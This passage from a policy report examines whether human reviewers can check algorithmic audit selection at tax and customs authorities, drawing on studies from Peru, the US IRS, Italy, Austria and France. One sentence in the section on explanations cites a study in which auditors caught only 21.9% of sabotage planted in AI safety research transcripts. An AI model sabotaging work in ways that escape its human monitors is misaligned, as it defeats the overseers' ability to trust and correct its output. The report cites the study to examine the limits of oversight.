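Corruption is a likely reason. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, found that about 10% of declarations at the country's main port went to inspectors in breach of the rule that assignment should be random. These declarations carried a higher risk of evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they had arranged to receive the most valuable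 ones, so a manager who judged inspectors by the revenue they brought in would have ranked them near the top.

The trial can't measure deference, because human analysts wrote the comments and none was deliberately wrong. An inspector who followed every comment without thinking would have done well. Customs inspectors can also check some advice almost at once by scanning or opening a container, while an auditor of a consulting firm has no comparable test. The finding about high stakes probably applies better to tax, at least in systems where one official both checks the evidence and negotiates the bill.

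### Who receives the case in Peru

A reviewer's ability to question a model also depends on which cases they get. The experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, mentioned earlier in connection with Senegal, is relevant here because tax authorities must also decide whether managers or software should assign cases.

The agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a backlog in 2023. An algorithm drew up a list of cases for each analyst, balancing workloads and accounting for legal deadlines. The agency gave these lists to a randomly chosen group of analysts. For the rest, it erased the lists and asked managers to distribute the same cases as they saw fit. The final sample had 1,405 cases and 95 analysts, 56 with lists from the algorithm and 39 with lists from managers.

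After adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate a fall of 5 percentage points in the share of cases finished on time, which averaged 40% overall. Without the adjustment, the fall is 4.3 points and not statistically significant. A test that reshuffled analysts between the groups 1,000 times gave a p-value of 0.07, so chance remains a possible explanation.

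The data give some support to the explanation that managers matched cases to analysts' experience. When managers assigned cases, those given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to other analysts. When the algorithm assigned them, the difference was only 3 points. The fall in timely completion was also concentrated in complex cases, although this pattern is only marginally significant. However, the managers had fewer analysts to consider than usual, which may have made their choices better than normal.

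Ferreira and Cermeño León found no detectable change in fines or in how often firms appealed. A second part of the experiment added suggested completion dates to some cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. The increase appeared mainly in cases that managers had assigned, but the difference between those and the other cases was too imprecise to be sure of.

This experiment didn't test whether experienced analysts catch more errors, because no one in it reviewed a model's judgment about a firm. But it suggests that a tax authority could weaken its oversight by sending flagged returns to whoever is free. An auditor who knows shipping may easily spot a false flag on a shipping company that a new recruit would miss. The algorithm in Peru had no measure of analysts' skill or sector knowledge. A tax authority could at least record sector knowledge, and it could let managers swap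 cases after the software has made its lists.

### Explanations and AI-generated work

Explanations can help experts who are able to check them. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes experiments in manufacturing and medicine in which some experts saw only a model's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap marking the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. In the first experiment, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments. Experts who saw the heatmaps did better.

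That benefit may not carry over to reason codes in tax. A factory worker can see whether the marked part of a circuit board has a defect, but an auditor who sees the label "vehicle expenses" has to ask for receipts, which may take weeks to get. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which explanations led people to rely too much on a model.

Longer AI-generated work can be much harder to check. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors with AI assistance scored only 21.9% on average at identifying planted faults.

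### An experiment that tax authorities could run

A tax authority could test deference directly with closed files from random audits, because it already knows how those audits ended and a reviewer's mistake would not harm the taxpayer. Each file would go to several reviewers. Some would see the model's real score, and others would see a score that researchers had deliberately made wrong, either by setting a few inputs to zero, as in the Allegheny fault, or by substituting another taxpayer's score. The researchers would assign the versions at random, so the files with wrong scores would be no riskier than the rest, unlike at the hotline.

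The experiment wouldn't have to be large. To detect a gap of 9 percentage points, like the one at the hotline, researchers would need about 450 decisions with correct scores and 450 with wrong ones. Thirty reviewers could produce these by reading 30 files each, though researchers should plan for somewhat more decisions because those made by the same person tend to be alike. They could also give some reviewers reason codes, or less time, to see whether either changes the result.

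Reviewers would know they were being tested and might check more carefully than usual, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on how well they detect errors. If they missed most of the wrong scores even then, the authority would have little reason to expect them to do better in their daily work.

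## Model errors found in audit records

A reviewer could do well in such a test and still miss errors that no single file contains. *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that Black taxpayers accounted for 43% of audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US tax credit for workers on low and middle incomes. An auditor who had worked through hundreds of these files couldn't have said whether 43% was too high without knowing that Black taxpayers made only 21% of EITC claims. The files couldn't have supplied that figure, because most claims never reach an auditor.

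*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of the research behind the article. The team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, analysed about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't collect data on race or use race to select returns.

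### Estimating race from names and addresses

The team calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the odds that any one of them is Black are 12 to 88. Suppose also that a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, that the surname is three times as common, and that Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by 2, 3 and 4 gives 288 to 88, a probability of about 77%. This method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which probably isn't true, but the results hardly changed when the team used addresses alone.

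The researchers used two methods to turn these probabilities into audit rates. The first splits each return between the groups, so the taxpayer in the example counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This estimate is probably too low, because splitting returns mixes the groups. The second method fits a straight line to the relationship between the probabilities and audits, then compares the audit rates at 0% and 100%. The resulting gap of 1.34 percentage points is probably too high, because a name or an address can also indicate poverty, which affects audits whatever a person's race.

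The true gap lies between these estimates only if the two methods err in opposite directions. The researchers checked this by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The condition held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. It was less certain for people who didn't claim the credit, but the estimated gap among them was small, at 0.10 to 0.18 points.

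### What the audits were looking for

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. In the team's main breakdown, the difference in claim rates explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. About 70% of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black EITC claimants more often than other EITC claimants, though other reasonable breakdowns put that share between 32% and 83%.

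An IRS program called the Dependent Database selects about three-quarters of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns that the agency audits. It is meant to find people who claim refundable credits without qualifying for them. Refundable credits can pay out more than a person owes in tax. The program combines rules with risk scores and uses data such as custody and birth records. Officials do not review its selections.

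To test whether that purpose mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had audited at random. They selected 1.45% of the EITC returns in this sample, close to the actual audit rate, under four rules.

| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
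| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The two rules based on true amounts are benchmarks, since no authority knows those amounts in advance. The racial gap reversed when the target was total dollars owed. The largest sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits mostly involve children who don't meet the rules, for example because they didn't live with the claimant for more than half the year. Random audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns.

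In the simulation, 89% of the returns with the largest predicted overclaims did understate tax, so an official reviewing the selected files would have found little to object to. To find reasons to doubt the selection, the official would have needed to review the business returns that the program had left out.

The choice of target explains only part of the disparity. Selecting returns by predicted overclaims produced a wider gap than selecting them by true overclaims, which suggests that the prediction model adds to the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the available data, such as proxies for child custody, predict errors better for some groups than for others. The IRS's formulas are confidential, so the simulation is only a stand-in for them, but it produced a gap very similar to the real one.

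The program did what the IRS designed it to do, so the main problem is a policy choice, though one with a practical defence. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Switching the target to total dollars would raise the share of audits involving such income from 3% to 93%. By these averages, the cost per audit would rise about tenfold, from $33 to $345, while the underreporting per selected return would less than double. A manager with a fixed budget could reasonably conclude that the IRS could not afford the switch this year.

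The IRS has since revised its strategy for EITC audits, and TIGTA (2025) planned to assess whether selection under the new strategy was fair. Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps in several years between 2010 and 2018. Someone would have to repeat the calculation on newer returns to learn whether the gap has narrowed.

### Whether a return is wrong, or by how much

What a model predicts also affects how audits are spread across income groups. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used the same random audits to compare classification and regression models. The classification models predict whether a return understates tax by more than $200, while the regression models predict the amount understated, so the two types rank people differently.

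| | Waiter | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return is wrong | 80% | 40% |
| Tax understated if it is | $600 | $20,000 |
| Expected amount | $480 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $20 | $1,000 |
| Expected amount per dollar of cost | $24 | $8 |

A classification model ranks the waiter first, but a regression model ranks the consultant first. Ranking by return on cost puts the waiter first again.

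Misreporting becomes more common as income rises, and the average amount misreported is highest in the top tenth of earners. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million. In simulations using real returns and a fixed number of audits, more flexible classification models were more accurate, but they moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. An analyst who compared these models on accuracy alone would have recommended the ones that widened the gap between who misreports most and who is audited. Regression models moved audits substantially towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue.

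Black and colleagues also tried to correct the classification models. Standard fairness techniques, applied across income groups, reduced some of the differences but lost a lot of revenue. Requiring audit rates to rise with income lost much less. When the researchers maximised return on cost, audits fell almost entirely on lower-income taxpayers, even with regression models. These results probably understate what high earners owe, because random audits miss some of their evasion.

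The IRS has a pilot model for selecting individual returns, but a former Treasury secretary had told the agency not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households with incomes below $400,000. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the IRS's research office acknowledged that managers would have to resolve how this directive affects the model before using it. An auditor looking at a single return can't tell whether the agency is keeping to such a limit.

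### Replacing the weakest audits in Italy

*Refining public policies with machine learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, compares a model's audit choices with those of Italian officials. It uses about 19 million returns from sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012, of which the revenue agency had audited 257,701. The researchers had no random audits to learn from, so they needed another way to account for having results only for the returns officials had chosen to audit.

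The agency has five years to audit a return, and the return doesn't change in the meantime. If an office passed over a return for three years and audited it in the fourth or fifth, the records show what an earlier audit would have found. The study therefore uses these late audits to stand in for returns that officials overlooked.

*Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* describes a random forest trained on about 162,000 audited returns and tested on another 40,553. The model predicted individual results poorly, explaining 13% of the variation in detected evasion, but its average predictions for groups of similar returns were close to the truth. Dropping the 10% of early audits that the model ranked lowest would have reduced detected evasion by only 3.1%. Replacing them with the same number of highly ranked late audits from the same offices would have raised detected evasion by 39%,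 or 38% in an earlier version of the paper. This implies that the replacements uncovered roughly four times as much evasion as an average early audit.

Individual errors largely average out across thousands of returns, so the head of an audit office should take such an imprecise prediction into account, even though an inspector would have good reason to doubt it for a single return.

The study suggests that officials spent part of their time on cases that their own data already marked as poor. Ranked by predicted recovery, the bottom 9% of audits brought in an average of about €1,045, less than the €1,700 that an audit costs, and 80% of them brought in nothing. (The researchers counted recovery as zero whenever a taxpayer appealed, failed to respond or paid only in part.)

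This result doesn't show that a model working alone would beat the officials. They had chosen both the discarded cases and the replacements, and the model had learned only from returns they had chosen. The 39% is the gain from reordering cases that officials considered worth auditing at some point. Bringing late audits forward would add little over the full five years, because the agency did them anyway. A lasting gain is possible only if the unaudited returns, about 98% of the total, include some as good as the best late audits.

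Battaglini and colleagues argue that offices have little reason to postpone promising cases, and they show that late audits produced results similar to other audits. This makes their assumption plausible, but it can't show what the unaudited returns contain. They also calculated that the gain would be 6.5% if the replacements were only average. An authority would be safer budgeting for a gain near 6.5% until it has audited some of the returns the model selects.

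Detected evasion also doesn't fully measure what an audit achieves. About 7% of audited taxpayers appealed, and another 37% neither paid nor appealed in time. Replacing a tenth of audits with the model's selections would add €175 million a year in detected evasion, but only €28 million in recovered tax when the model targets recovery. The calculation keeps the number of audits constant, so it doesn't account for any extra hours larger cases take.

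Immediate recovery also leaves out what taxpayers do after an audit. In *Predicting the Deterrence Effect of Tax Audits*, Rabasco and Battiston (2023) built a model to identify people likely to declare more income after an audit. They estimate that these people would declare €14,461 more on average, compared with €205 for all audited taxpayers. In Pakistan, Lacoste and Farooq found that choosing audits for their immediate recovery was worse than choosing them for their long-run effect on tax paid. Some of the Italian audits that looked weak may have had similar long-run effects.

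### What the IRS could show about its models

In May 2025, TIGTA criticized the IRS for not properly evaluating its models in use. This criticism applies to the anomaly model for mid-sized corporations, which the IRS deployed in March 2021. Between September 2018 and September 2021, the IRS spent $3.9 million on contracts to develop and manage the model. When TIGTA reviewed it, the division in charge had no specific data on the results of the audits the model had led to.

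TIGTA recommended that the IRS feed audit results back into its models and set up a plan to measure whether the models deliver the expected benefits and to correct drift. It also recommended combining several algorithms where appropriate, for example by adding one that looks for unusual trends over several years. The IRS agreed to all three recommendations, though it said it already combined algorithms where that made sense. The public record of TIGTA's recommendations lists some of them as open.

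In March 2026, TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reported the first results from a model that helps the IRS select large partnerships for audit. Of the 82 partnerships selected with its help, 36 cases had closed by the end of 2025, and 33 of those (92%) ended with no change. The no-change rate for all partnership audits was 47% for tax year 2021. But large partnerships have long had high no-change rates, averaging above 80% for tax years 2010 to 2018, according to GAO figures published by Tax Notes.

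The 92% no-change rate is likely to fall, because audits that find nothing tend to close first. Even if every remaining case led to an adjustment, about 40% of the 82 audits would still have ended with no change. TIGTA suggests that the IRS may need to refine its selection models. Another possible explanation is that the auditors missed misreporting, since income can pass through many layers of connected partnerships.

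Like a classification model, the no-change rate counts a $300 adjustment and a $30 million one equally. The IRS's pilot model for individual returns raised more tax per audit hour but led to more no-change audits, so it would look like a failure on this measure. A manager who had to reduce the rate would have a reason to prefer small, near-certain errors, and pursuing those pulls audits away from high earners. Reporting the rate alongside the tax recovered and the hours spent would show that trade-off.

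TIGTA also found that the partnership model never scored 2,204 qualifying returns for tax year 2021, because the IRS ran it only once and these returns were filed after February 2023. Partnerships whose financial year doesn't match the calendar year can file later, so some of them could escape this layer of review. Classifiers couldn't have noticed the omission because those returns never reached them, but comparing the list of returns filed with the list of returns scored would have revealed it. The IRS agreed to develop procedures for running the selection process several times a year.

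Slow reviews can leave an authority without the audit results it needs to learn from. In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained discrepancies. It received no answer from 163 and rejected the answers of 182 others. Two agents were supposed to review each answer at the same time, but because of staff shortages, the second review began only after the first had finished. In April 2024, the IRS decided not to audit any of these 345 partnerships because too little time remained before the legal deadline and other work took priority. It will therefore never learn how many of them had underreported their income.

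### A unit that can test models on outcomes

Finding these errors takes different skills from reviewing files. Analysts have to assemble data on every return, including those the model rejected or never received, and work out what would have happened under another rule. The American race study required tax economists, statisticians and people who understood the rules for claiming children. Treasury staff also matched names to voter records in a separate, protected environment so that the other researchers saw only anonymous data. According to Stanford HAI, a presidential order on racial equity prompted the project, and the IRS previously had neither the motivation nor the ability to do the work.

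A tax authority could have a permanent unit look for model errors in audit records instead of waiting for outside researchers to do it. The unit would need access to models that contractors had built, and its managers shouldn't be the people who chose those models. It would also need a steady supply of random audits. The American researchers had to pool five years of them to make their simulations more precise.

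The unit could run some checks before audits finished. As soon as the model had selected returns, the unit could compare selection rates across incomes, regions or estimated racial groups, and it could check the same day whether any returns were missing. It would need audit outcomes to find out why a gap existed and what another target would have produced. The race study used returns from 2014 because that was the latest year with nearly complete results, so an authority that relied on outcomes alone could run a faulty model for years before finding the fault.

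Outcome records can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When a taxpayer doesn't answer a mail audit, the IRS generally disallows the claim. The file then shows an adjustment, so the flag looks correct even if the taxpayer was entitled to the credit but never understood the letter. Training a model on such results without marking them would train it to select people who don't reply.

The records also don't show why a reviewer agreed with a score. To learn whether the agreement was independent, an authority would have to record the reviewer's own judgment before showing the score. The IRS classifiers who screen returns for its corporate anomaly model already work without seeing the scores. If the IRS kept their judgments with the scores and audit results, and also audited a sample of the returns they rejected, it could measure how often the classifiers and the model were each right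 when they disagreed.

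## What Austrian tax auditors say about model-selected cases

For *Exploring the Use of Predictive Analytics by Austrian Tax Authorities*, Staudinger, Schuetz and Luketina (2025) asked Austrian auditors how they use a model's suggestions. Austria's finance ministry set up a Predictive Analytics Competence Center in 2016/17 to help choose which companies to audit.

The researchers held two interviews with experts at the centre and sent 13 questions to 146 auditors in Vienna and Graz, of whom only 31 (21%) replied. They sorted the answers by theme instead of counting them, so they report that "many" auditors made a complaint without giving a number. Even if they had counted 20 of the 31 making the same complaint, the true share among all 146 could be anywhere between 14% and 92%, depending on the other 115. The answers are the auditors' own accounts of their work, which nobody compared with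 their files. The study is useful for describing how a model changes the job, but it did not measure how often auditors notice that a model is wrong.

### Two ways of selecting companies

Experienced Austrian auditors used to select most cases by going through taxpayers' data and passing on the most suspicious ones. They still select some companies, while others are chosen at random or because they haven't been audited for a long time. The centre looks for companies where an audit is likely to bring in at least €10,000.

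For ordinary company audits, the centre's software sorts past audit cases into clusters of similar companies and trains a separate classification model on each cluster. A new company goes into the cluster it most resembles, and that cluster's model predicts whether it is a likely fraud case. This way, a hotel's wage bill is not compared with a software firm's. The centre also tried adding expert-written rules, but these did not improve the predictions. In its slides, the Predictive Analytics Competence Center mentions up to 70 risk models and defines the risk value as the probability of finding a "red" case.

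The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's web page *Predictive Analytics Competence Center* says the centre often uses supervised models. If an earlier auditor overlooked a fraud, such a model is trained with that company as an example of an honest one.

The centre uses a different system for missing-trader fraud, in which a company buys goods free of VAT from another EU country, sells them with VAT and disappears before paying the tax. These companies don't last long, so the centre scores all cases twice a month. By the time enough audits had finished to train a model on a new pattern, the fraudsters might have changed their methods. Experts therefore write rules, and can add one as soon as they spot a new pattern. There are about 150 rules, some of which use the output of a predictive model.

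Each rule that a company triggers adds to the company's score, which might run from 0 to 999. A traffic-light display shows whether a rule's weight is low, medium or high. Data scientists set each weight individually and can switch off rules that don't suit a particular case. A rule that counts for little alone can count for a lot in combination with others. The table gives four examples of rules from Staudinger and colleagues, and its last column is an inference about what an auditor could do with each.

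| Rule | Weight | Trigger | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to Eurofisc watchlist | High | Someone at the company has a link to another company on an EU warning list for VAT fraud | Confirm that it is the same person and find out what the other company did |
| High overall risk | High | A predictive model gives a high risk score | Hardly at all, because the reason is another score |
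| Few employees | Medium | The company has fewer than four employees | Ask whether the business needs more |
| Multiple address usage | Low | More than 13 companies share the address | Find out whether it is a business centre or an accountant's office |

A consultant who has just started a firm with one colleague and rents a desk in a business centre would trigger the last two rules, but an auditor could see within minutes that both have an innocent explanation. The "high overall risk" rule carries more weight and gives the auditor much less to test.

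Data scientists can attach a written explanation to each rule, and the auditor receives it with the case. If the rule comes from expert knowledge, the data scientists only have to write that knowledge down, but they can only occasionally explain a rule that depends on an opaque model, and the explanation is often vague.

### Cases that auditors cannot turn down

According to an expert at the centre, team leaders always begin by asking why they should audit a company, and the answer often disappoints them. One auditor wrote that it was often impossible to understand the focus of an audit and that background information on the selection "is not communicated". Another could not always reconstruct the information that came with a case.

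These complaints seem inconsistent with the paper's description of one type of VAT audit, in which the auditor sees the risk factors and knows exactly why the authority chose the company. The complaints may come from ordinary company audits, where the prediction depends entirely on clustering and classification, but the quotations don't identify the system. Staudinger and colleagues suggest another reason for the complaints, that data scientists and auditors have different standards. A data scientist may count any hint from an opaque model as a success, while an auditor needs to know which accounts to examine.

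Even if they ask for a reason, auditors must audit every case the system selects, according to Staudinger and colleagues. If a model kept giving restaurants high scores because of the type of food they serve, auditors would have to keep visiting them. Unlike Senegal's inspectors, who could leave a case undone, Austrian auditors can disagree with the model only during the audit, by dropping a flagged point or closing the case without a change.

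Auditors also can't base a tax bill on a flag alone, because the authority has to document which problems in the taxpayer's files justify the claim and how it arrived at the amount. If Austrian auditors defer to the model, the more likely error is therefore that they deal with the flagged points and miss something else.

### More paperwork and late results

Several auditors said model-selected cases involve more documentation. "There is much more to document," one wrote. Another felt forced to write up matters they would not otherwise have needed to record, and a third mentioned the formal feedback required at the end of a case.

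The centre needs these records to test its current predictions and train its next models. The auditor does the extra work now, but any benefit goes to whoever receives a better-chosen case later. An auditor who sees no benefit from the work has little reason to do it carefully, and careless records make the next model worse. Staudinger and colleagues accept that the work initially takes time away from auditing, but expect it to be worthwhile.

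Results typically reach the centre about half a year after it selects a case, and sometimes later. One of the experts said this delay makes the models much harder to maintain and improve. If missing-trader cases take that long, the centre will score every company about a dozen more times before it learns whether a new rule works.

Even then, the results are hard to interpret. The centre can compare the share of its cases that turned out to be fraud with the share among cases selected in other ways. But auditors receive hints about where to look in the centre's cases, so a higher share could mean that the model chose better companies to audit or that the hints made fraud easier to find. Staudinger and colleagues say that nobody can fully separate the two effects. The centre could separate them better by withholding the hints in a random sample of its cases. For missing-trader fraud, the authority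 also audits some randomly selected companies to check the selection process, which at least gives it a baseline.

### Unfamiliar material

One respondent said the system sometimes leads auditors to material they would not otherwise have seen and "in which one is also not so well versed". Staudinger and colleagues treat this mainly as a benefit, because an auditor may find something an ordinary audit would have missed.

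They give the example of a company whose documents all look sound but whose staff costs are much lower than those of similar companies, which an auditor can't see from a single file.

The respondent's remark also describes a problem for oversight. A flag is most useful when it concerns something the auditor would not have thought to examine, but auditors are often least able to judge such flags. Low staff costs, for example, might mean that wages are undeclared, or that the company uses subcontractors or employs the owner's family for a few hours a week. An auditor who doesn't know the trade may accept the first explanation offered, or spend days on a harmless difference. Managers might reduce this problem by matching cases to auditors' experience, as in Peru, but the Austrian paper doesn't say whether managers in Austria try this.

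### Working through the flagged points

One auditor gave the most direct account of deference, writing that "one is tempted to work off only the PACC points" in order to finish a case quickly. (PACC is the centre's abbreviation.) The auditor feared that colleagues would lose their initiative, and that young auditors in particular might rush into analyses and charts without first getting an overall impression of the company. The auditor also called the system "not bad".

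This is one auditor's opinion, partly about other people. The paper doesn't compare younger auditors with older ones, and an experienced auditor may well underestimate new colleagues. Still, the auditor's explanation is worth taking seriously because it was about the temptation to save time, not about believing the model. If that is the usual reason, a course on the weaknesses of risk scores would do little to help, because auditors with too many cases will stick to the model's list even when they know it misses things.

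The centre recommends that auditors carry out a regular audit of every case, whatever information comes with it. In a regular audit, auditors have a general guideline on which areas of a company to cover, and they can skip an area once an overview shows no sign of a problem. The advice is meant to have auditors decide what to leave out using their own judgment rather than the list of flagged points.

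The advice is sensible, but auditors who follow it lose the time they would save by keeping to the list. Staudinger and colleagues don't report how many follow it. The authority could find out by using the documentation it already requires to count how often auditors find problems outside the flagged areas. If those findings were much rarer in the centre's cases than in similar companies that auditors had selected themselves, auditors would probably be looking less widely in the centre's cases. This would also matter to the modellers, because narrow audits could create a feedback loop in the training data.

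### How much to tell an auditor

Staudinger and colleagues conclude that the centre has to find a balance between giving auditors too little information and too much. An auditor who receives only a company's name has to start from scratch, as Senegal's inspectors did with cases chosen by the risk score, but one who receives a detailed list of suspicious items may look at nothing else.

The amount of information is only part of the problem, though. Compare the label "staff costs" with the statement that staff costs are 40% below the average for 200 similar companies. The label directs the auditor's attention just as strongly, but the statement can be tested against the payroll, and the auditor can ask whether those 200 companies are really similar. Vague explanations may be the worst choice, since they narrow the search without helping the auditor to question the model. In Madagascar's customs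 trial, too, only comments that cited something specific, such as a price, led inspectors to report more fraud. (Even a specific explanation can mislead if it is only an approximation of how the model reached its score.)

The order in which auditors receive information may also matter. The respondent who worried about young auditors objected to them going into detail before they had formed an overall view. One option, which the study did not test, is for the centre to give the general reason for the selection at the start and the detailed points only after the auditor has written an audit plan.

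Some auditors also receive a prediction of how much back tax the audit will yield. This figure should be treated with particular caution because it can lead an auditor to stop too early. If the system predicts €15,000 and the auditor finds that much on the second day, closing the file looks reasonable, even if there is another €50,000 elsewhere in the accounts.

### French lists and who sorts them

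France gives its staff more power to reject a case, at least on paper. In *Rapport d'information sur les moyens de la direction générale des finances publiques*, a report to the National Assembly's finance committee, Feld (2026) describes how the tax authority uses data mining. Every quarter, a central office sends the audit services lists of tax files that contain a particular anomaly. Local teams sort the lists using their knowledge of the area, and decide which cases are worth auditing and whether they have the staff to do it.

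The share of business audits that start from these lists rose from 13.9% in 2018 to 57.3% in 2025. For audits of individuals, it rose from 40.3% in 2023 to 63.1% in 2025.

The authority had set a target of 50%. Amélie Verdier, its director general, told the committee in July 2026 that this was no longer a goal. She said that some departments were at 40% and others at 60%, and that a human always made the decision. Unions told Feld that managers in many services still push staff to use the lists.

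In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the finance ministry said that capping the share near half lets it regularly add new kinds of cases to the training data. Staff who choose their own cases in effect supply the model with examples it would not have picked. These examples can't replace random audits, though. Feld says the authority gave up on introducing random audits because it put revenue first, and recommends bringing them back.

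The union Solidaires says in a leaflet that staff have lost autonomy because they used to plan audits from their own knowledge and now receive lists of suspected companies that AI has selected in central offices. This appears to contradict Verdier, but both may be right about different offices. A budget report to the Assemblée nationale from October 2025 explains that most AI-targeted audits take place in national remote-audit centres, five for individuals and one, in Lorient, for businesses. These centres work through large numbers of simple anomalies from lists that the central administration draws up. An official in Lorient who receives the case of a builder in Marseille lacks the local knowledge that is supposed to make the sorting useful.

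The published shares don't show how carefully teams sort the listed cases. Suppose 600 of a team's 1,000 audits come from the lists. That share is 60% whether the central office sent 650 cases and the team accepted nearly all of them, or sent 6,000 and the team rejected nine out of ten. Verdier said that her office looks at which listed cases the services choose, so the authority should be able to calculate the rejection rate, but not tell whether the teams were right.

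The French authority's audit services tell its data team what they see in the field and suggest which data to combine, and the team draws up new lists every year in response. Since 2023, the authority has also evaluated how relevant its lists for individuals are. The gift and inheritance tax lists did worse than others because the authority had not matched its data well with information from notaries. Austria's auditors also report on each case, but the French arrangement lets auditors question the design of a list, which is where many errors start.

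### Dissatisfied staff and smaller yields

The largest survey of French tax staff comes from the same union. According to Feld, the union surveyed 7,800 people in 2023, and 85% were dissatisfied with the use of AI and thought the current systems added no more value than the ones they had replaced. The sample is about one in twelve of the authority's employees and far larger than the group of 31 Austrians, but its size doesn't correct for bias, and a union opposed to job cuts is likely to hear from people who share its view. The survey also covered AI in general, including systems unrelated to audits. Dissatisfaction doesn't show how staff treat flagged cases either, since an official who resents the lists may still work through them without question.

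Other French evidence helps explain the mood. According to the October 2025 report, unions had warned of a loss of meaning at work. The report gives no figures, and Feld was one of its two authors, so her later report is not independent confirmation. The national audit office, which has no such connection, found in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024) that the finance ministry very rarely consults staff or unions about how AI systems will affect jobs and workloads. The office also warned of more repetitive work, such as rereading a machine's suggestions, and work like that gives people little reason to stay alert.

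Staff who say they choose better cases than the software can cite revenue figures. France's Cour des comptes calculated in *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025) that audits from the software's lists made up 44% of all audits in 2023 but only 13.8% of the tax and penalties charged. They brought in an average of €3,473 each, compared with €16,676 for audits planned by local staff.

Feld concludes that the authority should rely more on its staff. The figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because the two groups contain different kinds of cases. The lists are meant to catch many simple inconsistencies, while staff also act on tip-offs from the police, customs and other agencies. Verdier argued that list cases are quick to deal with and leave auditors more time for difficult ones. On these averages, a list audit would bring in as much per hour as a locally planned one if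 it took about a fifth of the time. The authority doesn't record the hours spent on each audit, so nobody knows whether list audits are that quick.

Verdier's argument also reverses the Austrian advice to look beyond the flagged point at the rest of the company, because the French lists are meant to let auditors deal with that point and move on quickly. This is reasonable when the flag is a plain mismatch, such as a salary that an employer reported and the taxpayer left out. It is riskier for a business with complicated accounts, which may have more serious problems than the mismatch.

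The French plan also depends on experienced people taking the difficult cases. In the directorate that audits the largest companies, about 15% of the 292 auditor posts were vacant in 2024, and the median auditor had been there for less than three and a half years. Managers were signing off fewer of the auditors' cases, partly because some manager posts were also vacant. If new recruits elsewhere spend their first years clearing simple anomalies from a list, they will have had little practice in finding fraud that hasn't already been flagged.

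## Training and oversight rules, and how tax authorities meet them

Austria's analytics centre only recommends that auditors look beyond the points a model flags, but the United States has made staff training and human oversight formal conditions for using AI that influences tax audits. *IRS Policy for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (IRS, 2026), a chapter dated 10 February 2026 in the agency's internal manual, sets out these conditions.

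### Which models the US policy covers

The policy's strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect, for instance on someone's civil rights, privacy or access to government services. The policy presumes that 16 kinds of use are high-impact, including the use of AI that "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit" or which parts of a return will be audited.

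That wording covers both a model that ranks returns and one that suggests issues to the auditor. It probably also covers DIF, because the policy doesn't exclude any system for being too simple, although IRS managers told TIGTA that DIF is not AI. The policy does exclude systems that run only on rules written by people. But a badly written rule can produce as many false flags as a badly trained model, so the staff who handle its flags may need just as much training.

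Managers can rebut the presumption that a model is high-impact. If an IRS division wants to use a model that ranks restaurants' returns for audit, for example, an "accountable official", usually a manager or executive who answers for the results, decides whether the model is high-impact. An official who decides that it isn't must justify this in writing to the chief data and analytics officer. The AI Assurance Team, which includes lawyers and privacy and technology specialists from several divisions, then reviews the decision and advises an internal board. The board, which the chief data and analytics officer co-chairs, makes the final decision.

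The official's most obvious argument would be that the model's output is not a principal basis for the audit. With most of the IRS's compliance tools, a person reviews the score before deciding whether to open an audit, so the official could say the decision rests on that person's judgment. If the board agreed, the policy would no longer require the division to train that person.

Whether the argument is true depends on how the reviewer behaves. If the reviewer glances at each flagged return and approves nearly all of them, the score is the principal basis for the audits, regardless of the official procedure. The division could test this by recording some reviewers' judgments before they see the score, but the policy requires only a written justification.

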